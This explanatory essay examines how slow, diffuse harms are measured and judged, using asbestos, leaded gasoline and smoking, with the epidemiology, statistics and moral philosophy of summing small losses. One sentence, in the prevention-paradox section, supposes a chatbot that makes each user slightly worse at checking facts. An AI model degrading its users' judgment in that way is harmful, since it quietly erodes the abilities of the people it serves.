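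The government tightened the rules again after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for only a few months. It adopted a complete ban in 1998, which took effect in 1999. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos in 1965, soon after most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma, instead of 1993, there would have been some 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected.

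### Why the problem kept looking solved

Gee and Greenberg describe a recurring mistake in this history that they call the "pensioners' party fallacy". When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual party as evidence that the dust was safe. This evidence left out those who had died or were too ill to come. A company doctor had made a similar argument in 1952, after hearing that many men over 70 were still working in Canada's asbestos mines. Deane had warned against this reasoning in 1898, noting that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive.

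The other mistake was to blame disease only on past working conditions. In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker who said the nine or ten other people in his first workroom had all died at around 30. Murray told a government inquiry in 1906 that factories now took more care over dust, so the disease was less likely to recur. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease, and no one checked the patient's story. A 1965 study of the Rochdale workers concluded that the hazards to life there had possibly "been completely eliminated", even though few workers hired under the cleaner conditions had been there long enough to develop cancer.

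Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna". Today's patients are ill because of the dust levels of decades ago. By the time anyone can measure the effect of today's dust, levels will probably have fallen again, and people will again be able to argue that the illness reflects past exposure. Exposure had often fallen, as claimed, but nobody could know whether the new level was low enough to be safe.

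The table of insulation workers shows that a study that ends too soon provides almost no evidence of safety. Among 1,000 such men, the formula predicts about three mesothelioma deaths in the first 20 years and about 50 in the next 20. Selikoff's group of workers likewise had to be followed for 25 years before the excess of lung cancer was statistically clear.

One way to avoid the wait is to measure exposure directly. In Cancer Research UK's *Mesothelioma deaths to peak by 2015* (2005), Peto says he had assumed exposure was by then negligible, but that the death statistics would not confirm this for thirty years. He and his colleagues were therefore starting to examine lung samples from young men who had had surgery for a collapsed lung. Later research of this kind found fewer asbestos fibres in the lungs of each successive generation born between 1945 and 1965, closely matching the fall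 in their mesothelioma rates up to age 50. According to HSE, the amounts were lower still in people born later, whose death rates are not yet known. Such measurements are much better evidence of safety than a lack of deaths, but they depend on knowing in advance what to look for.

### The American ban

ASSP's *EPA bans ongoing uses of asbestos* links asbestos to more than 40,000 American deaths a year, and the United States is still phasing out its last uses. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most uses in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of that rule in 1991. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025), the court held that the EPA had not shown its rule was the "least burdensome" option, a requirement that Congress removed in 2016.

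In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind the country still imported. The main user was the chlorine industry. Its eight plants that still used asbestos must switch to other technologies within 12 years, and six of them within five (E&E News' *Biden admin bans asbestos*). In June 2025 the agency said it intended to reconsider parts of the rule, but a year later it was defending the rule in court.

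On 19 November 2026 the same appeals court dismissed every challenge to the 2024 rule. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the country's main chemicals law to survive such a challenge. The judges found that none of the challengers had shown an injury that entitled them to sue, so they did not decide whether the rule was lawful. Another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar rule on the solvent methylene chloride, so the asbestos ban could still be vulnerable.

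Some of the failed challenges came from unions and health groups that wanted a stricter rule. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, the court found that their general claims of increased exposure risk did not amount to a concrete and imminent injury. More specific evidence might have helped, but imminent injury is hard to show when the disease typically takes about 40 years to appear.

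## Leaded gasoline and small effects summed over whole populations

Leaded gasoline did not cause a signature disease like mesothelioma that would identify its victims. The few IQ points that each child lost show up only in averages and totals, so assessments of the harm depend on how researchers calculate these figures and on whether it makes sense to add such small losses together.

### The arithmetic of a small average loss

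The simplest measure is the total:

total harm = number of people exposed × average loss per person

If 100 million people lose 2.6 IQ points each, the total is 260 million points. Ten million people losing 26 points each would give the same total, although that would be a very different disaster.

A mean shift, a small change in a population's average, gives a better idea of what happens at the extremes. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which means that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score below 70 is one criterion for intellectual disability. If everyone loses d points, the whole curve slides down by d, and

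share below 70 = Φ((70 − (100 − d)) / 15)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For a loss of 2.6 points this is Φ(−1.83), or 3.4%. The table applies the formula to a population of 100 million.

| Average loss | Share below 70 | People below 70 | Share above 130 | People above 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3 million | 2.3% | 2.3 million |
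| 2.6 points | 3.4% | 3.4 million | 1.5% | 1.5 million |
| 5 points | 4.8% | 4.8 million | 1.0% | 1.0 million |

A loss too small for any parent to notice adds about 1.1 million people to the lowest group and shrinks the highest group by a third. A loss of 5 points adds 2.5 million people to the lowest group, more than doubling it.

The extra 1.1 million people lost 2.6 points each, like everyone else, and fell below 70 only because they started just above it. Their losses make up about 1% of the 260 million points lost. Measuring the harm by new cases of disability therefore overstates it for those people and leaves out almost all of the total.

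The calculation also assumes that everyone loses the same amount, whereas real exposure varied a lot. The baseline of 100 is the average of a hypothetical population without lead exposure. Ordinary scores would not show a shift like this, because test publishers periodically rescale their tests to keep the average at 100.

### What researchers found in children

Lead can take the place of calcium in the body, and it crosses both the placenta and the blood-brain barrier. Children also absorb more of the lead they swallow than adults do, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025). Obvious symptoms such as abdominal pain and clumsiness typically appear at 60 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) or more. Before 1970, American doctors used that level to define excessive exposure.

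In 1979 the American physician Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared children who had no signs of lead poisoning. They measured lead in dentine, the hard tissue under a tooth's enamel, which stores lead for years, while lead stays in the blood for only about 38 days. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on IQ tests and tests of speech and sound processing, and they behaved worse at school, as *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* identifies this study, which came 57 years after the first warnings about leaded fuel, as the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at relatively low exposure.

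Other researchers then followed children from birth or infancy and tested their blood repeatedly. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children’s Intellectual Function*, pooled seven of these studies, from Boston, Cincinnati, Cleveland, Rochester, Mexico City, Port Pirie in Australia, and Yugoslavia. They had data on 1,333 children who took an IQ test between the ages of about 5 and 10. After adjusting for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and the quality of the home environment, they found that a logarithmic curve fitted the results well:

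IQ loss = 2.70 × ln(higher blood lead / lower blood lead)

On this curve, every doubling of blood lead lowers IQ by about 1.9 points, whatever the starting level. A rise from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL lowers it by 3.9 points, a rise from 10 to 20 by 1.9, and a rise from 20 to 30 by 1.1. Lead therefore does the most damage per microgram at the lowest levels, and Lanphear and colleagues found no threshold below which it seemed safe.

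These are the figures as first published. Lanphear and colleagues' *Erratum* (2019) reports mistakes in the Boston data, including the use of scores from one part of the IQ test instead of the full score. Only 116 of the children were from Boston, and leaving out any one city had kept the estimate of 2.70 between 2.36 and 2.94, so the mistakes probably don't change the overall result much.

### Estimates for the United States and the world

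McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, applied results like these to everyone living in the United States in 2015. For people born from the mid-1970s onwards, they used a national survey that tested the blood of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No such survey exists for earlier years, so they estimated blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded gasoline, which childhood blood lead had closely followed as both fell between 1976 and 1993.

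"Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood" estimated that Americans had lost 824,097,690 IQ points to lead exposure, an average of 2.6 per person. The method is too rough to justify nine digits, so "about 800 million" would be more appropriate. The total covers lead from all sources, including paint and pipes, although gasoline was the main one for most of the period. It excludes people born before 1940.

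The loss was very uneven. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost an average of 5.9 IQ points, and nearly all of them had blood lead above 5 µg/dL as small children, a level that would have called for medical follow-up in 2015. In the late 1970s, average blood lead among children aged 3 to 5 was 20.8 µg/dL for Black children and 14.9 µg/dL for white children. If all 20.8 million people born between 1966 and 1970 had lost exactly 5.9 points, about 650,000 more of them would have scored below 70.

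Because the damage is largely permanent, the American total of lost IQ points will shrink mainly as the people affected die. McFarland and colleagues project that it will still be 709 million in 2030.

Estimates for the whole world are larger and less certain. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana calculated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points in 2019, according to a summary by the pollution charity Pure Earth. Children in low- and middle-income countries lost 729 million of those points, an average of 5.9 per child. Dividing 729 million by 5.9 gives about 124 million children, roughly one year's births in those countries, so this appears to be a yearly loss. If so, the world loses almost as many points every year as Americans of all ages had lost in total.

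Larsen and Sánchez-Triana put the cost of these losses and of deaths from heart disease at $6 trillion in 2019, with a range of $2.6 trillion to $9 trillion. MDedge, a medical news service, notes that many countries have no measurements of lead in blood. The estimate of deaths, which is also disputed, is about six times that of the Global Burden of Disease, a large international study of the causes of ill health. Brauer, who works on that study, told WYSO (2023) that he questioned the new numbers but agreed that deaths among adults deserve more attention.

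Chen and colleagues counted only the earnings that people aged 0 to 19 will lose because lead lowers their IQ, and excluded deaths. They estimate the loss at $3.4 trillion a year, just over 2% of the world's output, with a range of $780 billion to $4.9 trillion depending on the assumptions. Nearly all countries had stopped using leaded gasoline by 2019, so most of this lead comes from other sources, such as battery recycling, coal, paint and adulterated spices, and from soil that still contains lead from old exhaust fumes.

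### Confounding

The most common objection is that lead may be a marker of poverty. Poor families are more likely to live in old houses and near industrial sites, and their children would tend to score lower on IQ tests even without lead. Such confounding clearly exists. Before Lanphear and colleagues adjusted for differences between families, the coefficient in their equation was 4.66, so adjustment removed about 40% of the apparent effect. Better measures of family background might have removed more. In 1994, Stuart Pocock and colleagues reviewed 26 studies and concluded that low-level exposure might cause a small IQ deficit but that other explanations remained possible (*Lead Poisoning and Intelligence*).

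Ernhart, who had led one of the seven original studies, made a more specific criticism in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (2006). Lanphear and colleagues had four measures of exposure to choose from and used blood lead at the time of the IQ test because it had the strongest association with IQ. Ernhart argued that this association might be the strongest because of family circumstances that the analysis hadn't fully controlled for. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues replied in *Lead and IQ in Children* (2006) that the investigators, who then included Ernhart, had agreed to choose the measure this way before seeing the results.

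The reply answers the suspicion that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the best one. It doesn't fully answer Ernhart, because a rule that picks the strongest association will tend to pick an overestimate even if everyone agrees to it in advance. But the choice of measure affects the size of the result more than whether there is one. Across the range of exposure in the data, the four measures gave losses of 4.4 to 7.1 points, and all four were statistically significant.

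The best evidence against confounding comes from quasi-experiments, in which something unrelated to family background, such as a new regulation, changes how much lead children take in. Chen and colleagues describe a review of five such studies that used the same data to estimate lead's effect on cognition by both quasi-experimental and ordinary methods. The quasi-experimental estimates were systematically higher, but they should have been lower if poverty explained most of the association. The ordinary estimates were probably too low because a single blood test is a poor measure of long-term exposure, and this random error makes effects look smaller than they are. Most of these studies come from rich countries, so they provide less support for the global totals. Experiments on rodents and monkeys, in which researchers control the dose, also show that lead harms learning.

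### Low doses

A second objection is that the evidence at low blood lead levels is thin for a claim about hundreds of millions of children. Lanphear and colleagues found that IQ fell most steeply with rising blood lead in children whose levels had never reached 7.5 µg/dL, but there were only 103 such children, and 69 of them came from Rochester.

The logarithmic formula also can't hold at very low blood lead levels. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.016 µg/dL for preindustrial people. The formula implies that a rise from that level to 2.4 µg/dL would lower IQ by 13.5 points, which is hard to believe. Anyone who uses such a curve has to choose a level below which further reductions bring no benefit, and nobody knows exactly what that level is.

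The choice of assumptions matters a great deal for rich countries today, where blood lead levels are low. *Recent Developments in Low-Level Lead Exposure and Intellectual Impairment in Children* (Koller, Brown and colleagues, 2004) puts the average in developed countries at about 3 µg/dL. When Chen and colleagues switched to their most cautious assumptions, the estimated loss of lifetime earnings fell from 5.2% to 0.2% in North America, but only from 12.3% to 5.3% in Africa, where exposure is higher.

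The small group of 103 children matters mainly for deciding whether children who have never had much lead in their blood are safe. It matters much less for the decades of leaded gasoline. About half the children in the pooled studies had blood lead below 10 µg/dL when they took the IQ test, so there is plenty of data for comparing them with children at 15 or 20, which was normal for American children in the 1970s.

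### Adding up IQ points

The last main objection is that the total of 824 million IQ points may not measure anything real, because it adds up losses spread across many people. A one-point difference is well within the normal variation between two tests of the same child, and losing a point may matter more to some people than to others.

One response is to count only losses with a clear medical meaning. According to *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, earlier estimates of the health damage from lead counted IQ loss only when it brought someone below 70. As the mean shift would suggest, this leaves out most of the cost. *Calculation of the disease burden associated with environmental chemical exposures* compares a cost of $5 billion a year on this basis with $1.04 trillion when losses within the normal range also count.

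Defenders of the larger totals point out that earnings rise with IQ throughout the range, so there is no reason to ignore a fall from 105 to 102. Holtcamp (2012), in *Brain Tax*, reports a similar argument about several chemicals. Doctors may call an effect "clinically insignificant" because it hardly changes one child's prospects, but it can still be a substantial burden if it affects millions of children. Leonardo Trasande, the lead author of a study on low- and middle-income countries, estimated that each lost IQ point costs a child about 2% of lifetime earnings (*Lead-Based Decorative Paints*).

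The direction of the harm is well established and its rough size in IQ points is fairly well established, but the dollar estimates are much weaker. People with higher scores earn more partly because they beat others to good jobs. If everybody loses the same number of points, their ranking stays the same, so differences in earnings between individuals could overstate what a whole country loses. They could also understate it, if inventors and good administrators benefit many people besides themselves.

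### Many people at small risk

In 1985, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained why the worst-affected people often account for only a small part of a health problem. Most risk factors follow something like a bell curve, with a few people at high risk and many at low or moderate risk. As *Combating Disease Mongering* summarizes his argument, the many at lower risk can produce more cases of disease than the few at high risk, so lowering everyone's risk slightly can prevent more cases than treating only those few.

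Suppose 1 million people have a 5% risk of a disease and another 99 million have a 0.2% risk. The first group will have 50,000 cases and the second 198,000. A perfect treatment for everyone at high risk would prevent only about a fifth of all cases.

For lead, an even smaller share of the harm fell on the most exposed people. McFarland and colleagues estimate that 4.7 million Americans had childhood blood lead levels of 30 µg/dL or more, with an average loss of about 7.4 IQ points. Together they lost about 35 million points, or 4% of the national total. A programme that found and cured all these children would have been well worth having, but it would have left 96% of the loss in place.

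Rose also described the prevention paradox, in which a measure that brings large benefits to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. (Some papers, including *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, instead use the term for the claim that most cases come from people at low or moderate risk.) Someone who gives up salt for life will probably never know whether it prevented a stroke, and most people who do so would never have had one anyway. Rose concluded that people have little motivation to join in. He also worried about side effects, because even a small risk from the measure can outweigh a small benefit.

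The paradox also weakens political demand. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* observes that money and political attention tend to go to the people who appear most likely to benefit. When a child is hospitalized with lead poisoning, the family can speak to newspapers, and a politician who helps can expect some credit. Nobody can identify the child who would have scored 103 instead of 100 on an IQ test. The lead industry, by contrast, knew what it stood to lose, and its scientist Robert Kehoe dominated research on the subject for decades.

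But lead fits the paradox only in part. At Trasande's rate, which may not apply to the United States, an average loss of 2.6 IQ points would cost each American about 5% of lifetime earnings. Voters noticed when median income there fell by about 4% in the recession of 2007–08. Removing lead from gasoline also put very little burden on each driver, so the benefit per person was probably large by comparison, and demand was weak mostly because nobody could see the benefit. It would also have arrived decades later, when the children were working. Countries eventually phased out leaded fuel partly because it was incompatible with catalytic converters, which was a more visible problem.

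The distinction could matter for other slow harms, such as a chatbot that made each user slightly worse at checking facts. Measuring the loss and telling people about it could help if they stand to lose a lot and don't know it, but it won't change much if they don't act because each of them stands to lose very little.

### Whether imperceptible harms add up

Each driver who used leaded gasoline added lead to the blood of many children, but far too little for any instrument to detect. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong even if its effect on each person is this small (Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*).

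Parfit's best-known example is the Harmless Torturers, which Sanchez (2014) quotes in *Harrassment, Racism, & “Harmless Torturers”* and recommends for its many applications. A thousand torturers each used to inflict severe pain on one victim. Now each presses a button that very slightly increases the current to all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects never made an act wrong, no torturer would be doing wrong by the pain he adds, even though together they torture a thousand people. Parfit concluded that people should also ask what they do together with others.

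Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with him that it is wrong to ignore such effects, but calls his three main arguments "highly questionable". One of them is that a pain can become less bad by an amount too small to notice, so imperceptible harms and benefits must exist. A sceptic could reply that pain is a feeling, so it makes little sense to say a pain has got worse if the person who has it can't tell. Even if this is right about pain, the objection hardly applies to lead, because a child can lose some ability to reason without feeling anything, and researchers can detect the average loss with tests.

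Someone could accept Parfit's conclusion about the Harmless Torturers and still reject adding up small losses across many victims, which is how the figure of 824 million IQ points was reached. In Parfit's example, the small effects of many people's actions add up within each victim, so each victim ends up in severe pain.

In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) asks how much force others may use to stop one person from inflicting a small harm on each of a large number of people, a case closer to that of a lead producer. The abstract suggests that killing such a person could sometimes be permissible, which would make little sense if small harms to different people never added up.

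Other philosophers have resisted this kind of addition. John Taurek argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977) that suffering doesn't sum across people, because no one experiences the sum. If a thousand people each have a mild headache, none of them has a migraine. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), imagined a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and receiving painful shocks. The only way to free him at once is to interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should interrupt it however many viewers there are, because no single viewer's complaint comes close to the technician's. On a compromise view, many small harms can together outweigh other small harms or a somewhat larger one, but never a very severe one.

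None of these views does much to justify leaded gasoline. Someone who refuses to add up harms would compare one child with one driver. The child loses several IQ points for life, while without lead the driver would have paid slightly more for fuel or driven a less powerful car. The child has the stronger complaint, so there is no need to multiply by 100 million. The comparison should count the child's whole loss, not just the tiny part caused by that driver's car, because a ban removes the lead from every car at once.

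The dispute matters more when a government has to choose whom to help. Suppose it can afford either to treat a few thousand severely poisoned children or to reduce the exposure of several million enough to save each of them half an IQ point. The second option saves far more points in total. Taurek and Scanlon would give reasons to choose the first, and many people who accept adding up IQ points in a cost estimate would probably agree with them.

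Lead also kills adults. The 2019 Global Burden of Disease study attributed about 850,000 cardiovascular deaths a year to it. Each exposed person's risk is small, but death is not a trivial loss, so an objection to adding up trivial losses doesn't apply to these deaths.

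## How a harm without identifiable victims is detected

Nobody could identify a particular child who had lost 2.6 IQ points to lead, so researchers had to find the loss by comparing groups. This requires a measure of exposure, a measure of the outcome, and a baseline from unexposed people or from the population before exposure began. In the histories of lead and tobacco, each of these was at some point missing or badly wrong.

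### Rare diseases and common ones

A signature disease makes detection much easier because it is very rare without the exposure. If a town normally has one case of a rare cancer every ten years, three cases in a single year would happen by chance about once in 6,500 years, and a local doctor would probably ask what the patients had in common. Wagner and his colleagues needed only a few dozen cases to connect mesothelioma with asbestos. But in a region that normally has 1,000 heart attacks a year, chance alone typically moves the number up or down by about 30, so nobody would notice three more caused by an exposure.

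Recorded lung cancer deaths in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, according to *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950). Some experts doubted that this fifteenfold rise meant more people were getting the disease. They attributed all or most of it to better diagnosis, since doctors might earlier have recorded lung cancers as bronchitis. Percy Stocks, a medical statistician, replied that deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. Doll and Hill agreed that better diagnosis could not be the whole explanation, but the cause was still unclear because car exhausts, tarred roads and cigarettes had all become more common over the same period.

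### Lead that came from the laboratory

In the early 1960s, the prevailing view was that industry had at most doubled the amount of lead in the environment. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, came to doubt this through his work on the age of the Earth. He had to measure a microgram of lead or less, and lead from the laboratory's air and chemicals kept contaminating his samples.

Chemists correct for such contamination by running the whole procedure without a sample and subtracting the lead they find, which they call the blank. If they underestimate the blank, they attribute some of the laboratory's lead to the sample. Tilton (1998) explains in *Clair Cameron Patterson* that Patterson blamed this error for the belief that lead had only doubled. Patterson reduced the contamination itself by filtering the air, purifying his water and chemicals, and having his staff wear gowns and masks.

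If contamination adds the same amount c to two samples that really contain a and b, the measured ratio between them is

(a + c) / (b + c)

which approaches 1 as c grows. A dirty laboratory therefore makes clean and polluted samples look alike. Dorothy Settle and Patterson gave an extreme example in 1980. Government fisheries laboratories had reported 400 nanograms of lead per gram of fresh tuna and 700 in canned tuna, whose cans had lead solder in their seams. Settle and Patterson found 0.3 and 1,400, so the canned fish had almost 5,000 times as much lead as the fresh fish, not twice as much. When a fisheries laboratory analysed fresh tuna that Caltech had prepared, it still got 20. (Contamination doesn't explain why the government figure for canned tuna was only half of Caltech's.)

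Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's scientist, also had a contaminated baseline, because the people he used for comparison had been exposed to lead. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the second group was also exposed, he tested villagers outside Mexico City. They had lead in their blood too, but they cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. This account comes from *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998) by Needleman, who openly sides with Patterson, but the flaw in both comparisons is clear.

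In a 1965 paper, Patterson objected to calling the lead levels of modern people "normal". He wanted to call them "typical" and to reserve "natural" for levels before human pollution. *Lead*, Caltech's October 1965 summary of his findings, put average blood lead at 0.25 parts per million, or about 25 µg/dL. This was perhaps 100 times the natural level and not far below the 0.5 to 0.8 parts per million at which doctors recognized poisoning.

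Patterson had strong evidence that the lead was industrial. The proportions of lead's isotopes, which are forms of the element with different atomic weights, vary from ore to ore. He and his colleagues found the same proportions in air from Los Angeles, gasoline from San Diego and snow from an isolated slope of Mount Lassen, but different proportions in lead that had settled on the nearby ocean floor in prehistoric times.

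The natural level of lead in people was much less certain. Nobody had measured it, and Patterson inferred it from the abundance of chemically related metals such as calcium and barium. Toxicologists had some reason to be sceptical of a geochemist's inference about the human body. A leading toxicologist made a weaker objection, citing a World Health Organization conference at which fifteen nations had agreed that lead in blood and urine had not changed significantly in two decades. This didn't show that the level was natural, because the pollution could have begun before the measurements did.

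Researchers later measured past lead levels in old snow and bones. Snow in Greenland builds up in layers that scientists can date, and by 1970 Patterson's group had found over 100 times as much lead in modern layers as in pre-industrial ones. They found about a tenfold rise in Antarctica, but later work with better contamination controls reduced that to about twofold, so contamination had affected even Patterson's early measurements. Modern human bones contained 700 to 1,200 times as much lead as 1,600-year-old Peruvian skeletons but about the same amount of barium, which made it unlikely that the metals had simply washed out of the old bones during burial. If anything, Patterson's 1965 estimate of the natural lead level seems to have been too high.

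Ice can also show where the baseline needs correcting. Patterson and others reported in 1994 that Greenland ice contains lead pollution from Greek and Roman times, so a sample from before the industrial revolution isn't necessarily unpolluted.

Natural and typical levels are still sometimes confused. The Global Burden of Disease study starts counting harm at a blood lead level of 2.0 µg/dL because research at lower levels gave no consistent results. *Estimating the burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* explains this and notes that pre-industrial blood lead may have been as low as 0.018 µg/dL. *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure* cites the same study for a pre-industrial level of 2 µg/dL, but then questions that figure.

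### Degrees of poisoning

To show that extra lead in the body does harm, researchers needed both a true baseline and the right outcome to measure, but for decades they mostly counted deaths and severe brain damage.

Relying on doctors' diagnoses would have missed most cases of lead poisoning, even fairly serious ones. In 1925 Yandell Henderson warned that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would probably fail to recognize lead poisoning in a patient who had inhaled the metal, because the symptoms differed from those of swallowing it. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood* quotes his warning and adds that laboratories could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. Before then, a doctor who suspected lead had little means of checking.

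Kehoe treated lead poisoning as something a person either had or did not have. On that view, researchers should look for sick people, and they will find few, mostly in factories. Patterson told a Senate subcommittee in 1966 that classical poisoning was "just one extreme of a whole continuum of responses". If so, researchers should give a sensitive test to people who seem well and look for a dose-response relation, a change in the average result as exposure rises. Patterson did not yet have such results for children's intelligence. Needleman and his colleagues supplied them in 1979 by comparing lead in children's teeth with their test scores.

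### Smokers and non-smokers in London hospitals

The harm from tobacco was hard to detect for a different reason. Researchers could easily ask people whether they smoked, and death from lung cancer was a clear outcome, but almost all men smoked, so there were few male nonsmokers to compare them with.

Doll and Hill arranged for twenty London hospitals to notify them of cancer patients in 1948 and 1949. Hospital social workers interviewed 709 people with lung cancer. For each one, they also interviewed a patient without cancer who was the same sex, about the same age and usually in the same hospital. They asked when each patient had started smoking, how much he or she smoked and whether that had changed. Anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year counted as a smoker.

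Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The usual way to compare such groups is the odds ratio:

(647 / 2) / (622 / 27) ≈ 14

The first bracket is the number of smokers per non-smoker among the cancer patients, and the second is the same ratio for the other patients. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is close to the factor by which the exposure multiplies the risk. The table gives the same calculation for each level of smoking, counting pipe tobacco as its equivalent in cigarettes.

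| Most recent amount smoked per day | Men with lung cancer | Other male patients | Odds ratio compared with non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 1–4 cigarettes | 33 | 55 | 8 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 12 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 14 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 26 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 33 |

All these ratios depend on the two non-smokers with cancer. If there had been four, the overall ratio would have been 7. The 95% confidence interval for the observed overall ratio runs from about 3 to 59. The trend among smokers is more secure because it does not depend on those two men. Men who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had 3.3 times the odds of lung cancer of those who smoked one to four.

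Researchers would have found that same smaller figure if every man in London had smoked. They would have seen that heavy smoking was worse than light smoking but could not have measured the damage from light smoking. *The riddle of shiftwork and disturbed chronobiology* uses Doll and Hill's data to illustrate the mistakes that follow from ignoring how common an exposure is. Geoffrey Rose argued in 1985 that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude that lung cancer was genetic, since only inherited differences would separate the sick from the healthy.

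Doll and Hill spent much of their paper looking for errors. The most worrying was that the interviewers nearly always knew which patients had cancer and might have pressed them harder about smoking. They could test for this because the interviewers had also spoken to 209 patients who they wrongly thought had lung cancer. These patients' recorded smoking matched that of the other patients without the disease. Patients with lung cancer were also unlikely to have exaggerated their smoking, because people with other chest diseases did not report unusually heavy smoking.

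Lung-cancer patients were slightly less likely than the comparison patients to say they inhaled, which did not fit the idea that smoking caused the disease, and Doll and Hill could not explain it. Using hospital patients for comparison probably made smoking look safer than it was, since some of them may have been in hospital with heart or lung disease that smoking had caused.

In 1951 Doll and Hill reversed the design by asking British doctors about their smoking and then recording who died. *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (1954) reported the first results of the British Doctors Study, which eventually included 40,701 doctors. The doctors described their habits before any of the deaths under study, so the diagnosis could not influence their answers or the interviewers. After four and a half years, 1,714 of the men aged 35 or over had died, 84 of them from lung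 cancer. The yearly death rate from lung cancer was 7 per 100,000 for non-smokers, 47 for light smokers, 86 for moderate smokers and 166 for heavy smokers.

Heavy smokers died of lung cancer about 24 times as often as non-smokers, close to the ratios for heavy smokers in the hospital data. About 159 of every 166 lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers would not have occurred at the non-smokers' rate, so smoking very probably caused any given heavy smoker's lung cancer. Lead's effect on IQ could never be attributed to individuals with such confidence. Even among people with IQs below 70, an average loss of 2.6 points would account for only about one case in three, and no test could identify which.

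### When exposure falls

If nearly everyone is exposed, researchers can sometimes learn from a change in exposure over time. This works best for a measure that responds quickly, such as blood lead.

According to LEAD Action News, a US health survey selected 27,801 people between 1976 and 1980 and tested the blood of 9,933 of them for lead. CDC, the American public-health agency, reported from a preliminary analysis that average blood lead fell 36.7% over the period, from 15.8 to 10.0 µg/dL. It fell in both sexes and in every race and age group. The agency checked whether the survey had covered different regions, income groups or seasons in later years, and whether the laboratory's measurements had drifted, but found that none of these explained the fall.

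Joseph Annest and colleagues published the full analysis in 1983 and reported a slightly smaller fall in blood lead, 5.4 µg/dL. Blood lead closely followed the amount of lead in gasoline, and changes in diet or paint seemed unlikely to explain the trend. Poverty, the usual objection to comparisons between children, was also an unlikely explanation because the trend remained after the researchers adjusted for income.

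Because the survey relies on a shared trend, it is weaker evidence of how much blood lead came from gasoline than of the direction of the effect. Cry Wolf Project (1983) summarizes the paper as showing a 50% fall in gasoline lead and a 37% fall in blood lead. If nothing else had changed, gasoline would have accounted for about three-quarters of the lead in Americans' blood. Researchers in Turin traced gasoline lead by its isotopes and put its share at only about 30%. Americans may have taken in more lead from gasoline because they drove more, but their exposure from other sources, such as food cans, may also have been falling.

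Blood lead kept falling as lead was removed from gasoline and other products. The average in American adults dropped from 13.1 µg/dL in the late 1970s to 1.64 in 1999–2002, according to *Public and occupational health risks related to lead exposure*. But the survey measured exposure, not harm. Children's blood lead falls much faster than their intelligence recovers, so IQ losses could not have fallen as clearly within four years.

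### How large a study must be

Suppose researchers could randomly assign children to two groups, one of which would lose 2.6 IQ points. The number of children they would need in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 2.6)² ≈ 520

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ scores. The 1.96 comes from the usual rule that a difference is statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so four out of five such studies would detect the loss. With 520 children per group, the standard error of the difference is about 0.93 points, so a true difference of 2.6 points is 2.8 times the standard error.

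Because the formula squares the difference, halving the difference quadruples the number of children needed. Detecting a one-point loss requires about 3,500 children per group, and detecting a half-point loss requires about 14,000. Studies of this size are large but feasible, and sample size was never the main obstacle in research on lead.

One obstacle was that researchers could not ethically assign children to breathe lead. Ordinary comparisons are subject to confounding, which a larger sample does not remove. If poverty lowers exposed children's scores by 2 points and lead lowers them by another 2.6, a study of a million children that does not adjust for poverty will give a precise but wrong estimate of 4.6 points for lead.

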